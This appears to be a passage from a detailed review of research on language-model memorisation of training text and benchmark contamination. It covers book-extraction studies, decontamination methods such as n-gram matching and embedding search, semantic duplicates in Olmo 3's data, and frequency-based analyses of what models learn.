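Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran the largest extraction study of books, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used for its Llama models. They picked half of the 200 at random and chose the rest themselves, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

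The researchers moved a 100-token window through each book ten characters at a time, producing about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if p<sub>z</sub> was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a typical probability of 87% per token. They then calculated the share of each book's characters that fell within at least one extracted 50-token stretch.

By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. The share was under 2% for most of the 200 books, but about 96% for the first Harry Potter book and close to 100% for *1984*. The next table compares two books at stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta.

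| Model | *Harry Potter*, p<sub>z</sub> ≥ 1% | *Harry Potter*, p<sub>z</sub> ≥ 50% | *Sandman Slim*, p<sub>z</sub> ≥ 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models trained on both books. Popularity probably explains much of the difference between the books, since the web has many copies of *Harry Potter* and quotations from it. But popularity can't explain the difference between the two Llama models, which are about the same size. Newer Llama models generally memorised more than older ones of similar size, so something about the training must matter, such as how often the model saw each book. For *The Alchemist*, the memorised share was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B, but nobody outside the companies knows whether Qwen and DeepSeek trained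 on the whole book.

A model that reproduces only a small share of a book may still have memorised it. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token openings, but nearly 80% when given 800-token openings.

The team also got Llama 3.1 70B to write out all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D". The model continued from its own output, 50 tokens at a time, using a search for the most probable continuation. It tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter number. The result scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. That is too close to explain as predicting plausible English, but the book was an extreme case among those they tested.

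### How unlikely is a coincidence?

The 0.1% threshold is a cautious guess. To check it, the team ran the same procedure on books published after Llama 3.1's training data ended. In one of these novels, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations, the most probable passage had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use such comparisons to set the threshold. They paired *The Da Vinci Code* with a newer book by the same author and removed quotations from older works, which the model might have seen. Llama 3.1 70B gave the most probable passage left in the newer book a probability of around 10<sup>−21</sup>, or about 38% per token. Passages above that level cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, so the model has evidently retained something of most of the book. But in practice,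 even with 100,000 attempts per passage, one could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

One newer book is little evidence for setting a threshold, and for other pairs of books the threshold was as low as 10<sup>−27</sup>. But with a threshold 100,000 times higher, 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* is still above it, so the finding doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

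The same paper shows why extraction tests use 50 tokens. OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the next 10 tokens of 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data, and of about 1.8% of passages from 2024 articles, which were used to measure false positives. So roughly a quarter of the 10-token matches could be predictable text rather than memorised text. The true share could be higher, because the two groups of passages differ in date, a flaw that ruined many membership inference tests. With 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the training passages and only one of the 5,000 newer ones, and that one turned out to have been in the training data. The difference at 50 tokens is harder to explain by date.

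### What comes out without an attack?

Giving a model the opening of a training document is a deliberate attempt to make it recite. Barmina and colleagues wanted to know how often models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to make them, and designed a study called PropMe to find out. They used three fully open base models:

- Comma, with 7 billion weights, trained on Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed English text.
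- DFM Decoder, which is Comma after further training on 30 billion tokens, two-thirds of them from a Danish corpus called Dynaword and one-third from Common Pile.
- Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, trained on Dolma 3.

Each model got five kinds of input: nothing, one common word such as "The", an everyday sentence, a sentence from an unseen source similar to the training data, and the first 50 tokens of a training document. The team deleted any everyday sentence or sentence from the similar source that occurred in the corpus, which removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences for Olmo 3. They generated 10,000 texts of up to 256 tokens for each combination of model, corpus and input, and traced all 200,000 texts with their own version of OlmoTrace. The table gives the percentage of texts that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the corpus, not counting endless repetitions of one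 phrase.

| Model and corpus | No prompt | One word | Everyday sentence | Related sentence | Training opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 17.7 | 10.9 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| DFM Decoder, Dynaword | 11.0 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 10.1 |
| Olmo 3, Dolma 3 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 9.0 |

Prompting with everyday sentences drew out far less training text than prompting with openings from the training data, but repeated attempts raise the risk of a match. Between 3.3% and 7.2% of everyday sentences led to a long match in at least one of ten attempts, compared with 21.1% to 35.9% of training openings.

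Surprisingly, in three of the four pairs, the models copied at least as much with no prompt (first column) as they did from training openings. The exception was DFM Decoder, which writes mostly Danish without a prompt and so has little chance to copy English text. On a second measure, which also counts near-copies, the same three pairs again showed as much copying or more without a prompt, but only Olmo 3's difference was statistically significant.

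To compare the inputs, Barmina and colleagues divide the rate without an attack by the sum of the rates with and without one:

$$\text{propensity} = \frac{f_{\text{ordinary}}}{f_{\text{ordinary}} + f_{\text{attack}}}$$

A score of 0.5 means the model copies equally often either way. Olmo 3 scores 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0) = 0.82 with no prompt and 0.08 with everyday sentences. The score doesn't show how much the model copies, so it is only useful alongside the two rates.

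Most of the text copied without a prompt was licences, code and templates. DFM Decoder's longest Danish matches were formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Of the 100 Olmo 3 outputs the team inspected, chosen mainly for their long matches, 72 were code or coding exercises. Of everything Olmo 3 wrote without a prompt, 82% looked like code, although code makes up only about 7% of its pre-training mix. The sampling settings favoured probable tokens, which may have steered the model towards a few common ways of starting a document. Excluding code lowers Olmo 3's figure without a prompt from 41.4% to 8.7%, compared with 6.3% for training openings. Code therefore explains most of the gap, but the figure without a prompt is still higher when code is excluded.

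Repetition in the corpus doesn't explain all of the copying either. Some of the passages Comma copied begin with 50 tokens that occur exactly once in Common Pile. Such passages appeared in 6.6% of the texts it generated without a prompt and 5.1% of those it generated from the opening of a training document.

The study depended on being able to search the corpora. When a model writes with no prompt, there is no source document to compare its output with, so the only way to recognise copied text is to search the whole corpus. Searching also mattered when the prompts were openings of training documents. The models correctly continued the given document in only 1.0% to 2.2% of texts, but 9.0% to 13.6% of texts contained a long match from somewhere in the corpus. A standard extraction test, which checks only the given document, would have missed most of this copying.

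All three are base models, so the rates may be quite different for a chat model. People also make requests that name a book or an author without quoting any text, and the study did not include these.

### What does a match prove?

Short matches with the training data are weak evidence of memorisation. None of the sentences that Barmina and colleagues used as prompts occurred in full in the training data, but they shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average, and one shared a stretch of 49. A model may also have copied a matching passage from its prompt. When Cooper and colleagues asked a fine-tuned OLMo 2 model to repeat passages, it repeated training text and new text equally well.

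A study of books sold on Amazon shows how hard shorter matches are to interpret. Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) describes how the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty and co-workers looked for expressions that occur in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in infini-gram's web collection. Such expressions made up 41.6% of the text in 200 top-selling self-published books that a detector had flagged as substantially AI-written, 37.2% in 200 top-selling books with no detected AI text, and 19.1% in a set of prize-winning or nominated literature.

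Chakrabarty argues that an expression found in a few books but not on the web was probably taken from books. But the human-written bestsellers contain nearly as many of these expressions, and it seems unlikely that their writers copied more than a third of their text from obscure books. People who write in the same genre evidently arrive at the same rare phrases quite often. The remaining difference of 4.4 percentage points might be due to AI. It is statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the two groups of books could differ in other ways, such as subgenre. The literary books are an even looser comparison, as Ai2 acknowledges. Nobody searched the training data of the models that wrote the books, and nobody could have without knowing which models they were.

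A long match is good evidence that the model memorised the text, but not that it learned the text from the particular document displayed. If a licence occurs in 10,000 documents, OlmoTrace shows ten of them at random, and deleting any one of the 10,000 would make no noticeable difference to the model. In Olmo 3's unprompted texts, the typical long match began with 50 tokens that occur 18 times in the corpus. Showing that a document caused an output would require retraining the model without it, or estimating the effect of doing so.

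### When the exact text isn't there

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They found 151,598 passages of 50 tokens whose second half the model could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them.

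The team searched the data for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one, with small differences that an exact search misses. They then deleted any stretch of text that shared at least five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. About 1% of the completions survived this deletion, and a larger share of them were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen the particular passage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the exact-deletion experiment on a small OLMo 2 model, also reports that licences and other boilerplate were common among the memorised passages.

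Liu and colleagues conclude that a model can complete a text that wasn't in its training data. Cooper and colleagues object that a near-copy should count as the text itself, and that a completion is still evidence of memorisation if the model completes comparable new text much less often. The experiment supports both groups' positions. A completion can be misleading about whether a particular file was in the data, but it is usually a reliable sign that the model is reciting, because differences as small as a comma don't matter for that purpose.

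A model can learn to reproduce a text even when an exact search of its training data finds no phrase from it. In a further test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled copies of a recent text. In one version, they replaced every second token with a random one, varying the positions between copies, so that no copy shared even two consecutive tokens with the original. A Qwen model with only half a billion weights still learned to write out the original word for word.

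That was deliberate sabotage, but paraphrase has the same effect and is common on the web. A model can learn the solution to a problem from a page that explains it in other words, or it can reword an explanation it has memorised. In either case, a search may find no long match. Some newer search tools tolerate changed, added or missing words, but finding a thoroughly reworded test question requires comparing meaning.

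## Do checks for leaked test questions work?

Before training a model, developers usually search the data for benchmark questions and delete the documents that match, a step called decontamination. Nearly all the methods they have publicly described compare text strings, so these methods can find copied questions but tend to miss rewritten ones.

### Matching strings

OpenAI checked GPT-3's training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in test questions. According to *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a translated training corpus, GPT-3 made this kind of matching standard practice. For GPT-4, OpenAI matched strings of 50 characters instead. A single match can be an accident, so *Infini-gram mini* (2025) calculates how much of a question occurs in the corpus:

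$$\eta = \frac{\text{50-character strings from the question that occur in the corpus}}{\text{all 50-character strings from the question}}$$

A new string starts at each word. A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is at least 80%, and suspicious in between.

Fuzzy hashing compares whole documents. If A and B are the sets of overlapping three-word pieces in two texts, the similarity of the texts is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both together:

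$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Calculating J for every pair of documents in a large corpus would take too long, so MinHash estimates it. It turns each piece of a text into a scrambled number and keeps only the smallest. The chance that two texts have the same smallest number equals J, so the share of matches across a hundred different scrambling rules is a good estimate of J. A typical threshold for deleting a document as a duplicate is 0.8.

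A rewritten question can get past these filters, or trigger them only by accident. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CodeForces, a programming contest site. In the test problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes. Alice may only eat a cake tastier than any she has already eaten, Bob may eat any cake, and the task is to calculate how many cakes Alice will eat if both play optimally. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contains the same game, with the same names and limits but different wording.

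The two versions share at most 12 words in a row, counting numbers as words and ignoring symbols, so a 13-word filter misses the copy. A 50-character filter finds it, but only because both versions contain "the sum of n over all test cases does not exceed 5000". That phrase is common in programming contests, so the filter would also flag unrelated problems. Most of the three-word sequences differ, so the similarity is far below 0.8.

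Looser filters would catch the cakes but not every duplicate. One exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for the volume of a sphere. Its match in Olmo 3's pre-training data is a tiny function in another programming language, and the longest string they share is only about ten characters, around the fraction 4/3. A filter that deleted every document with that little overlap would also delete a lot of ordinary code.

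String matching can't find test questions that have been translated. *MultiSynt/MT* describes a corpus translated into 36 languages, whose makers searched the source documents for test questions before translating them and flagged 34,969 documents.

### Searching by meaning

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that would teach a model to solve a test item even if the wording is different. These include harder problems that contain the test problem, and problems with a different story but the same algorithm.

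They searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data and all the data used to fine-tune Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without lengthy reasoning. This came to about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The team then measured how close each training text was to each test item by the cosine of the angle between their lists:

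$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Computing the embeddings took about two days on eight graphics processors. Problems with a high cosine similarity aren't always duplicates. Almost none of the candidate pairs below about 0.35 were duplicates, and between 60% and 85% of those above 0.8 were. The team therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether 100 close matches per test problem from each of five training datasets were duplicates. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, rechecked the pairs that Flash accepted.

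The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the 468 CodeForces problems. If the team had checked only the closest match for each CodeForces problem, that figure would have been 28.4%. They found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries.

They then applied several filters to the pairs they had found. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each one removed.

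| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word runs | 6.09 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4's 50-character strings | 6.52 | 0.27 |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| Fuzzy hashing with 13-word runs | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| All filters tested, combined | 10.87 | 0.57 |

These numbers make the filters look worse than they are. Ai2 had already filtered Olmo 3's data for leaked test questions, so the search mostly found those that a string filter had missed. The table shows that a second round of filtering adds little, but it doesn't measure the share of all leaked questions that such filters catch. The team found only one exact copy among the MBPP pairs, which suggests that filtering works on exact copies or that there were few to begin with.

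In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the training item is a different problem with the same algorithm. Near-verbatim copies and same-language paraphrases together make up only about a quarter of the CodeForces pairs and a fifth of the MBPP pairs. But 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs were near-verbatim, more than all the filters together removed.

### How good was the judge?

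Spiesberger and colleagues checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. The judge accepted as duplicates at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. It missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs and 16.5% of the MBPP pairs in which the training problem was broader and included the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs in any category of non-duplicates. The team concludes that its figures are lower bounds, because the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported.

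That reasoning works for MBPP, where about 40% of the pairs sampled from the closest 0.1% were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. It is less safe for CodeForces, where real duplicates are rare and one false alarm is enough to count a problem as contaminated. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of 0.3% would flag 78% of the problems that had no duplicates, since 1 − 0.997<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.78. The second judge presumably removed many of the false alarms, but the published error rates are for the first. The second judge's instructions were also looser than the definition of a semantic duplicate, because it had to decide whether the training problem gave significant insight into a major part of the test problem, not whether it was enough to solve it.

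A duplicate question can also come with a wrong answer, as both of the examples above do. The program that accompanies the cake problem has Bob make the move that gets Alice the most cakes, although Bob wants her to eat as few as possible. The sphere function divides 4 by 3 in a language that rounds the result down to 1, so it computes the wrong volume. Training on these items could still familiarise a model with the problems, but it probably wouldn't teach the model the correct answers.

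### Half of a benchmark, word for word

The search also found a leak that any string filter should have caught. ZebraLogic is a set of 1,000 logic puzzles, such as working out who lives in which house from a list of clues. At least 49.5% of the puzzles appeared word for word in Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement-learning data, including at least 70% of those on grids of four by four and larger. Presumably Ai2's filter hadn't covered this benchmark or this dataset. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

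ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, the model that recited most of HumanEval, may be a similar case. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* found that another Chinese base model, MiMo-V2.5, recited 73.8% of the same benchmark. Rewording can't explain word-for-word recitation. A search for matching 13-word runs would have been enough if someone had run it on the right data and deleted the matches.

The effect of the ZebraLogic leak on Olmo 3's score is uncertain. The model scored 18% after training to imitate example answers, 28.4% after training on preference pairs and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think direct training on the test probably caused the last increase. That is plausible, but the score rose more than twice as much in the previous step, where they found no duplicates. Reinforcement learning on other puzzles could also have contributed to the last increase.

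The model hadn't memorised all the leaked answers, or it would have scored at least 49.5%. Reinforcement learning rewards answers the model finds for itself, so the model may learn little from a puzzle it never solves. *The Contamination Paradox* argues more generally that the effect of a leak depends on the model's capacity and on how far its training loss falls when it memorises the test.

### How much do duplicates help?

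To measure the effect of duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct on copies or semantic duplicates of one half. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. To make synthetic duplicates for MuSR, they kept the logic of each mystery and generated a new story, sometimes also changing facts that didn't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, a model reworded the clues, and for MBPP, a model wrote alternative solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked reasoning that Olmo learned from.

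The table shows accuracy in percent. "Seen" is the half with copies or duplicates in the training data, and "unseen" is the other half. The MuSR duplicates in the table are the most heavily altered ones, and the ZebraLogic duplicates are paraphrases.

| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies: seen / unseen | Semantic duplicates: seen / unseen | Related benchmark: before / after duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
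| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 28.3 / 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 50.1 / 49.3 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 55.3 / 67.0 |

The model improved by about 20 points on both halves of MuSR but hardly at all on TrueDetective, another benchmark of detective stories. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that training on duplicates of some questions helps with other questions from the same benchmark but not with related benchmarks. The model learned more than the answers, since it improved on questions whose duplicates it never saw, but what it learned seems to work only on that benchmark's kind of question.

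The MuSR result is the clearest of the three, but it has little to do with duplication. The model did no better on the seen half, as it should have if the duplicates had leaked anything about particular test questions. A simpler explanation is that it learned to solve this kind of mystery, in which case training on new mysteries from the same generator would have helped just as much. The team didn't test that. They did train on the texts in Olmo's data that were most similar to MuSR, which barely helped, but none of those texts resembled MuSR problems. The experiment therefore shows that loosely similar text doesn't explain the gain, but practice on the same kind of problem still could.

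Some of the gain also came from the teacher. Claude Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the MuSR mysteries itself. In one experiment, Olmo trained on exact copies reached 87.1% when Claude wrote the reasoning and 82.5% when the weaker GPT-4.1 mini wrote it.

The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weak, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%. The test is far too hard for Olmo, so the model could get better at solving mysteries without scoring higher. The related benchmark for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, and there is little reason to expect training on logic puzzles to improve those scores.

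The results for the other two benchmarks don't fit the pattern well. Paraphrases of ZebraLogic puzzles barely changed accuracy, and the most heavily altered versions lowered it by more than 8 points on both halves. Because of the leak, the model had already trained on many of the "unseen" puzzles. Semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised accuracy on HumanEval, a related programming benchmark, by 11.7 points, which is more than they raised it on MBPP itself. Shallow generalisation would produce the opposite result. The 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP is also only about 1.5 standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent.

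### A realistic dose

Normal training data contains far fewer duplicates than these experiments used, so the team ran another with fewer. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, or about 4 in 10,000. To match that rate, the team replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 test questions. The next table shows accuracy on the other 125 questions after ten passes through the data.

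| Model | No duplicates | Semantic duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points in all three models. The result is most convincing for Qwen3.5, which already had a 12.6-point lead after five passes, when Olmo showed no difference. The clean Olmo run fell from 57.4% to about 50%, which is the score expected from guessing because each mystery has two suspects.

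The number of duplicates per question was realistic, but the total was not, because the team duplicated all 125 questions at once, making one training example in 20 a murder mystery. The number per question also comes from MBPP, whose exercises are so ordinary that any large collection of code will contain them. The search found only a few duplicates of each CodeForces problem and none of the MuSR questions. Other models could have seen more duplicates, though, because developers now deliberately generate rewritten problems for training, and the team searched only 1% of the pre-training data.

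The experiments show that rewritten test questions can raise a score, but measuring how much they raised Olmo 3's score would require retraining the model without them. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because nobody can do the same search on a model whose training data is secret.

### Cheating or practice?

Whether semantic duplicates count as contamination depends partly on how contamination is defined. One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. The study counts a problem about finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum as a duplicate. Replacing each 0 with +1 and each 1 with −1 lets the same algorithm solve both. But a programmer who knew the second problem would get credit in an exam for noticing the connection.

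In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) regard training on the test questions themselves as wrong, but training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Training on the test task includes putting multiple-choice questions in the pre-training data, or choosing data because it improves benchmark scores. They object that developers do this to different degrees, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

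They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this formula to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

A is accuracy, C is the amount of pre-training computation, r is the score from guessing, and c<sub>e</sub> is the point where models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark.

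Another experiment makes it unlikely that newer models owe their lead on MMLU to leaked questions. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag usually score a model by the probability it assigns to each possible answer, without listing the options. In this format, newer models had no significant advantage. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same, so the difference must come from skill at multiple choice. The lead on MMLU also disappeared when the options were left out.

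Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same practice before testing it. They compare uneven preparation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal for everyone. Equal practice works for differences in preparation, but it wouldn't remove the advantage of a model that had memorised the answers. Testers must also be able to fine-tune each model, and the score measures what a model can learn to do rather than how it performs as released.

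*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* makes a similar distinction between "benchmaxxing", when a developer trains on synthetic questions like those in the test, and "benchleaking", when the test questions themselves enter the training data. By these definitions, most of the CodeForces duplicates would not be leaks, and the MuSR experiment would be mainly about benchmaxxing.

How closely training exercises may resemble test questions depends on what the score is supposed to show. Someone who wants a model to pick the even numbers out of a list has no reason to care that it was trained on thousands of such exercises. That training matters to someone who takes a high MBPP score as evidence that the model can write programs unlike any it has seen. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that a model might be useful even if all its generalisation were shallow, but they want developers to say so. They also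 recommend reporting the score on a related benchmark next to each main one, provided the model scores well above chance on the related benchmark. That seems more practical than trying to delete every exercise that resembles a test question.

### What developers report

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most models had no public statistics on the overlap between their training data and the tests. Among the reports from large developers that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, every method described in any detail compared strings. The Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a semantic check but didn't explain it. Newer releases often included no information about decontamination or referred readers to older reports. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, however, has a section on decontamination, and its methods include matching runs of 20 tokens.

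Some smaller or more open projects give more detail. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for runs of eight tokens that a document shared with a test item. Its makers extended each match token by token to see how much of the test item the document contained, and removed documents that scored 0.85 or more. The report says this method won't find paraphrased or translated questions. It also says the makers removed contamination only for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results, so anyone testing the model on another benchmark would have to check the data again.

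Other developers also search for text with a similar meaning. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) combines matching of eight-word runs with an embedding search that keeps pairs with a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.95. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, duplicates were already becoming common between 0.4 and 0.7, though the same cosine can indicate different degrees of similarity in different embedding models.

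*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) goes further by using a language model as a judge, much as Spiesberger and colleagues did. The developers compared their fine-tuning data with 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples. These made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the total. When the developers planted contaminated examples to test the judge, it caught 87.5% of one set and 79.1% of another, with one false alarm. This is one of the few reports that let readers estimate how much the check missed. It also shows that checking for matches in meaning is feasible for fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than a pre-training corpus.

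The number of deleted documents doesn't show how much the remaining leaks raised a score, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* asks developers to publish adjusted scores as well. Some checks look for signs of memorisation in the answers. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. A Claude model compares each repair with the official one and rates from 0 to 1 how likely the tested model is to have memorised it. The rating can't be conclusive, because two programmers may independently fix a small bug in the same way.

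Tests for AI agents need a broader check because their grading rules can leak separately from the questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-copies and similar meaning, but it leaves out reference answers and hidden grading rules. It could find a copy of a Terminal-Bench task, but not a training task that only revealed a hidden grading rule, the kind of leak that Kimi K3.1's answers suggested.

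## Which parts of a corpus support an ability?

A model that answers a test question correctly must have learned how from text in its training corpus, even if the corpus contains no copy of the question. A search can't find that text unless the researcher knows what to look for. Researchers have two main alternatives. One is to count how often the question's terms occur in the corpus and check whether accuracy rises with the count. The other, training-data attribution, uses the model's weights to estimate how much each document contributed to an answer.

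### Counting numbers

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model trained on the Pile, on questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was at most 50. For each first number, they calculated the model's average accuracy and counted how often the number occurred in the Pile. They then subtracted the accuracy on the rarest tenth of numbers from the accuracy on the most common tenth. For conversions between units of time, they counted how often the number occurred within a few words of the unit.

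| Task | Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Gap between common and rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Years to months | 8 | 45.4% | 55.0 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

Even the rare numbers occurred millions of times in the training data, so GPT-J had plenty of chances to learn what they mean. Razeghi and colleagues argue that a model that had learned to multiply would do about as well with 23 as with 24, but GPT-J's accuracy on the two differed by more than 20 points.

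Common numbers are also easier to multiply because they tend to be small or round. For example, 10 × 37 is easier than 87 × 37. A model with a genuine but unreliable method would therefore also be more accurate on common numbers. Comparing 23 with 24 is fairer, but 24 has many small factors, while 23 is prime. Razeghi and colleagues say that they aren't making a causal claim and may not have eliminated every confounder.

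The lack of a gap for decades is also ambiguous. The model may have learned to append a zero, which works for any number, or it may have memorised all the answers. Razeghi and colleagues accept that the absence of a gap probably wouldn't be enough to show reasoning.

### Comparing tasks

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, counted pairs of phrases, one from the question and one from the answer. If s is a phrase in the question and a is a related phrase in the answer, the corpus gives an estimate of how strongly s predicts a:

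$$P_{\text{corpus}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\text{times } s \text{ and } a \text{ occur in the same document}}{\text{times } s \text{ occurs}}$$

If "capital of France" occurs 1,000 times, and in 900 of those cases the document also contains "Paris", the estimate is 0.9. The team calculated such estimates for all the pairs in a benchmark and measured their rank correlation with the probabilities the model gave to the same answer phrases. They call this correlation "distributional memorization".

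Wang and colleagues used Pythia models of up to 12 billion weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 and increased with model size. On the MMLU subjects that mostly require knowledge, it exceeded 0.25 but decreased with model size. It wasn't significant for translation or for the word problems of GSM8K. They conclude that larger models get better at trivia by memorising more, and at the other tasks by generalising more.

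The conclusion about trivia is reasonable, but the one about word problems is much weaker. The study treats a low correlation as evidence of generalisation, even though a model that writes nonsense would also have a low correlation. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so there was little ability to explain.

The corpus can still matter when the correlation is low. Translations were better for languages whose phrase pairs occurred more often in the Pile, although the model's probabilities didn't follow the frequencies of individual pairs. These results don't show whether the model has learned to translate from French, and so produces new phrases, or just has more French to copy. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation because larger models produced more phrase pairs that never occurred in the corpus. This is some evidence for it, but wrong translations can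 also be pairs that never occurred there.

### What Olmo 3 knows about drugs

Many drug names have a standard ending that indicates the type of drug. Ampicillin and other penicillins end in "-cillin", so someone who sees an unfamiliar name with this ending can guess that the drug is an antibiotic. In *What's in a Name?*, Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models also use these endings. They gave ten models invented names, and the models were more likely to treat a name as a real drug if it had a standard ending, as in "dimicillin", than if the ending was also invented. Some models accepted "tablecillin" as a real drug.

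The team then took 653 real drugs and replaced the beginning of each name, the ending or both with invented syllables. In one test, the model had to choose the drug's definition from four options. Let p be the probability it gives the right definition. The share of its apparent knowledge that comes from the ending alone is

$$\text{ending score} = \frac{p(\text{dimicillin}) - p(\text{dimiglimto})}{p(\text{ampicillin}) - p(\text{dimiglimto})}$$

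For example, if the probabilities were 0.9 for ampicillin, 0.7 for dimicillin and 0.1 for dimiglimto, the score would be (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. A similar score measures how much the beginning of the name contributes, and the remainder requires the whole name. The team averaged the scores over ten invented versions of each drug name.

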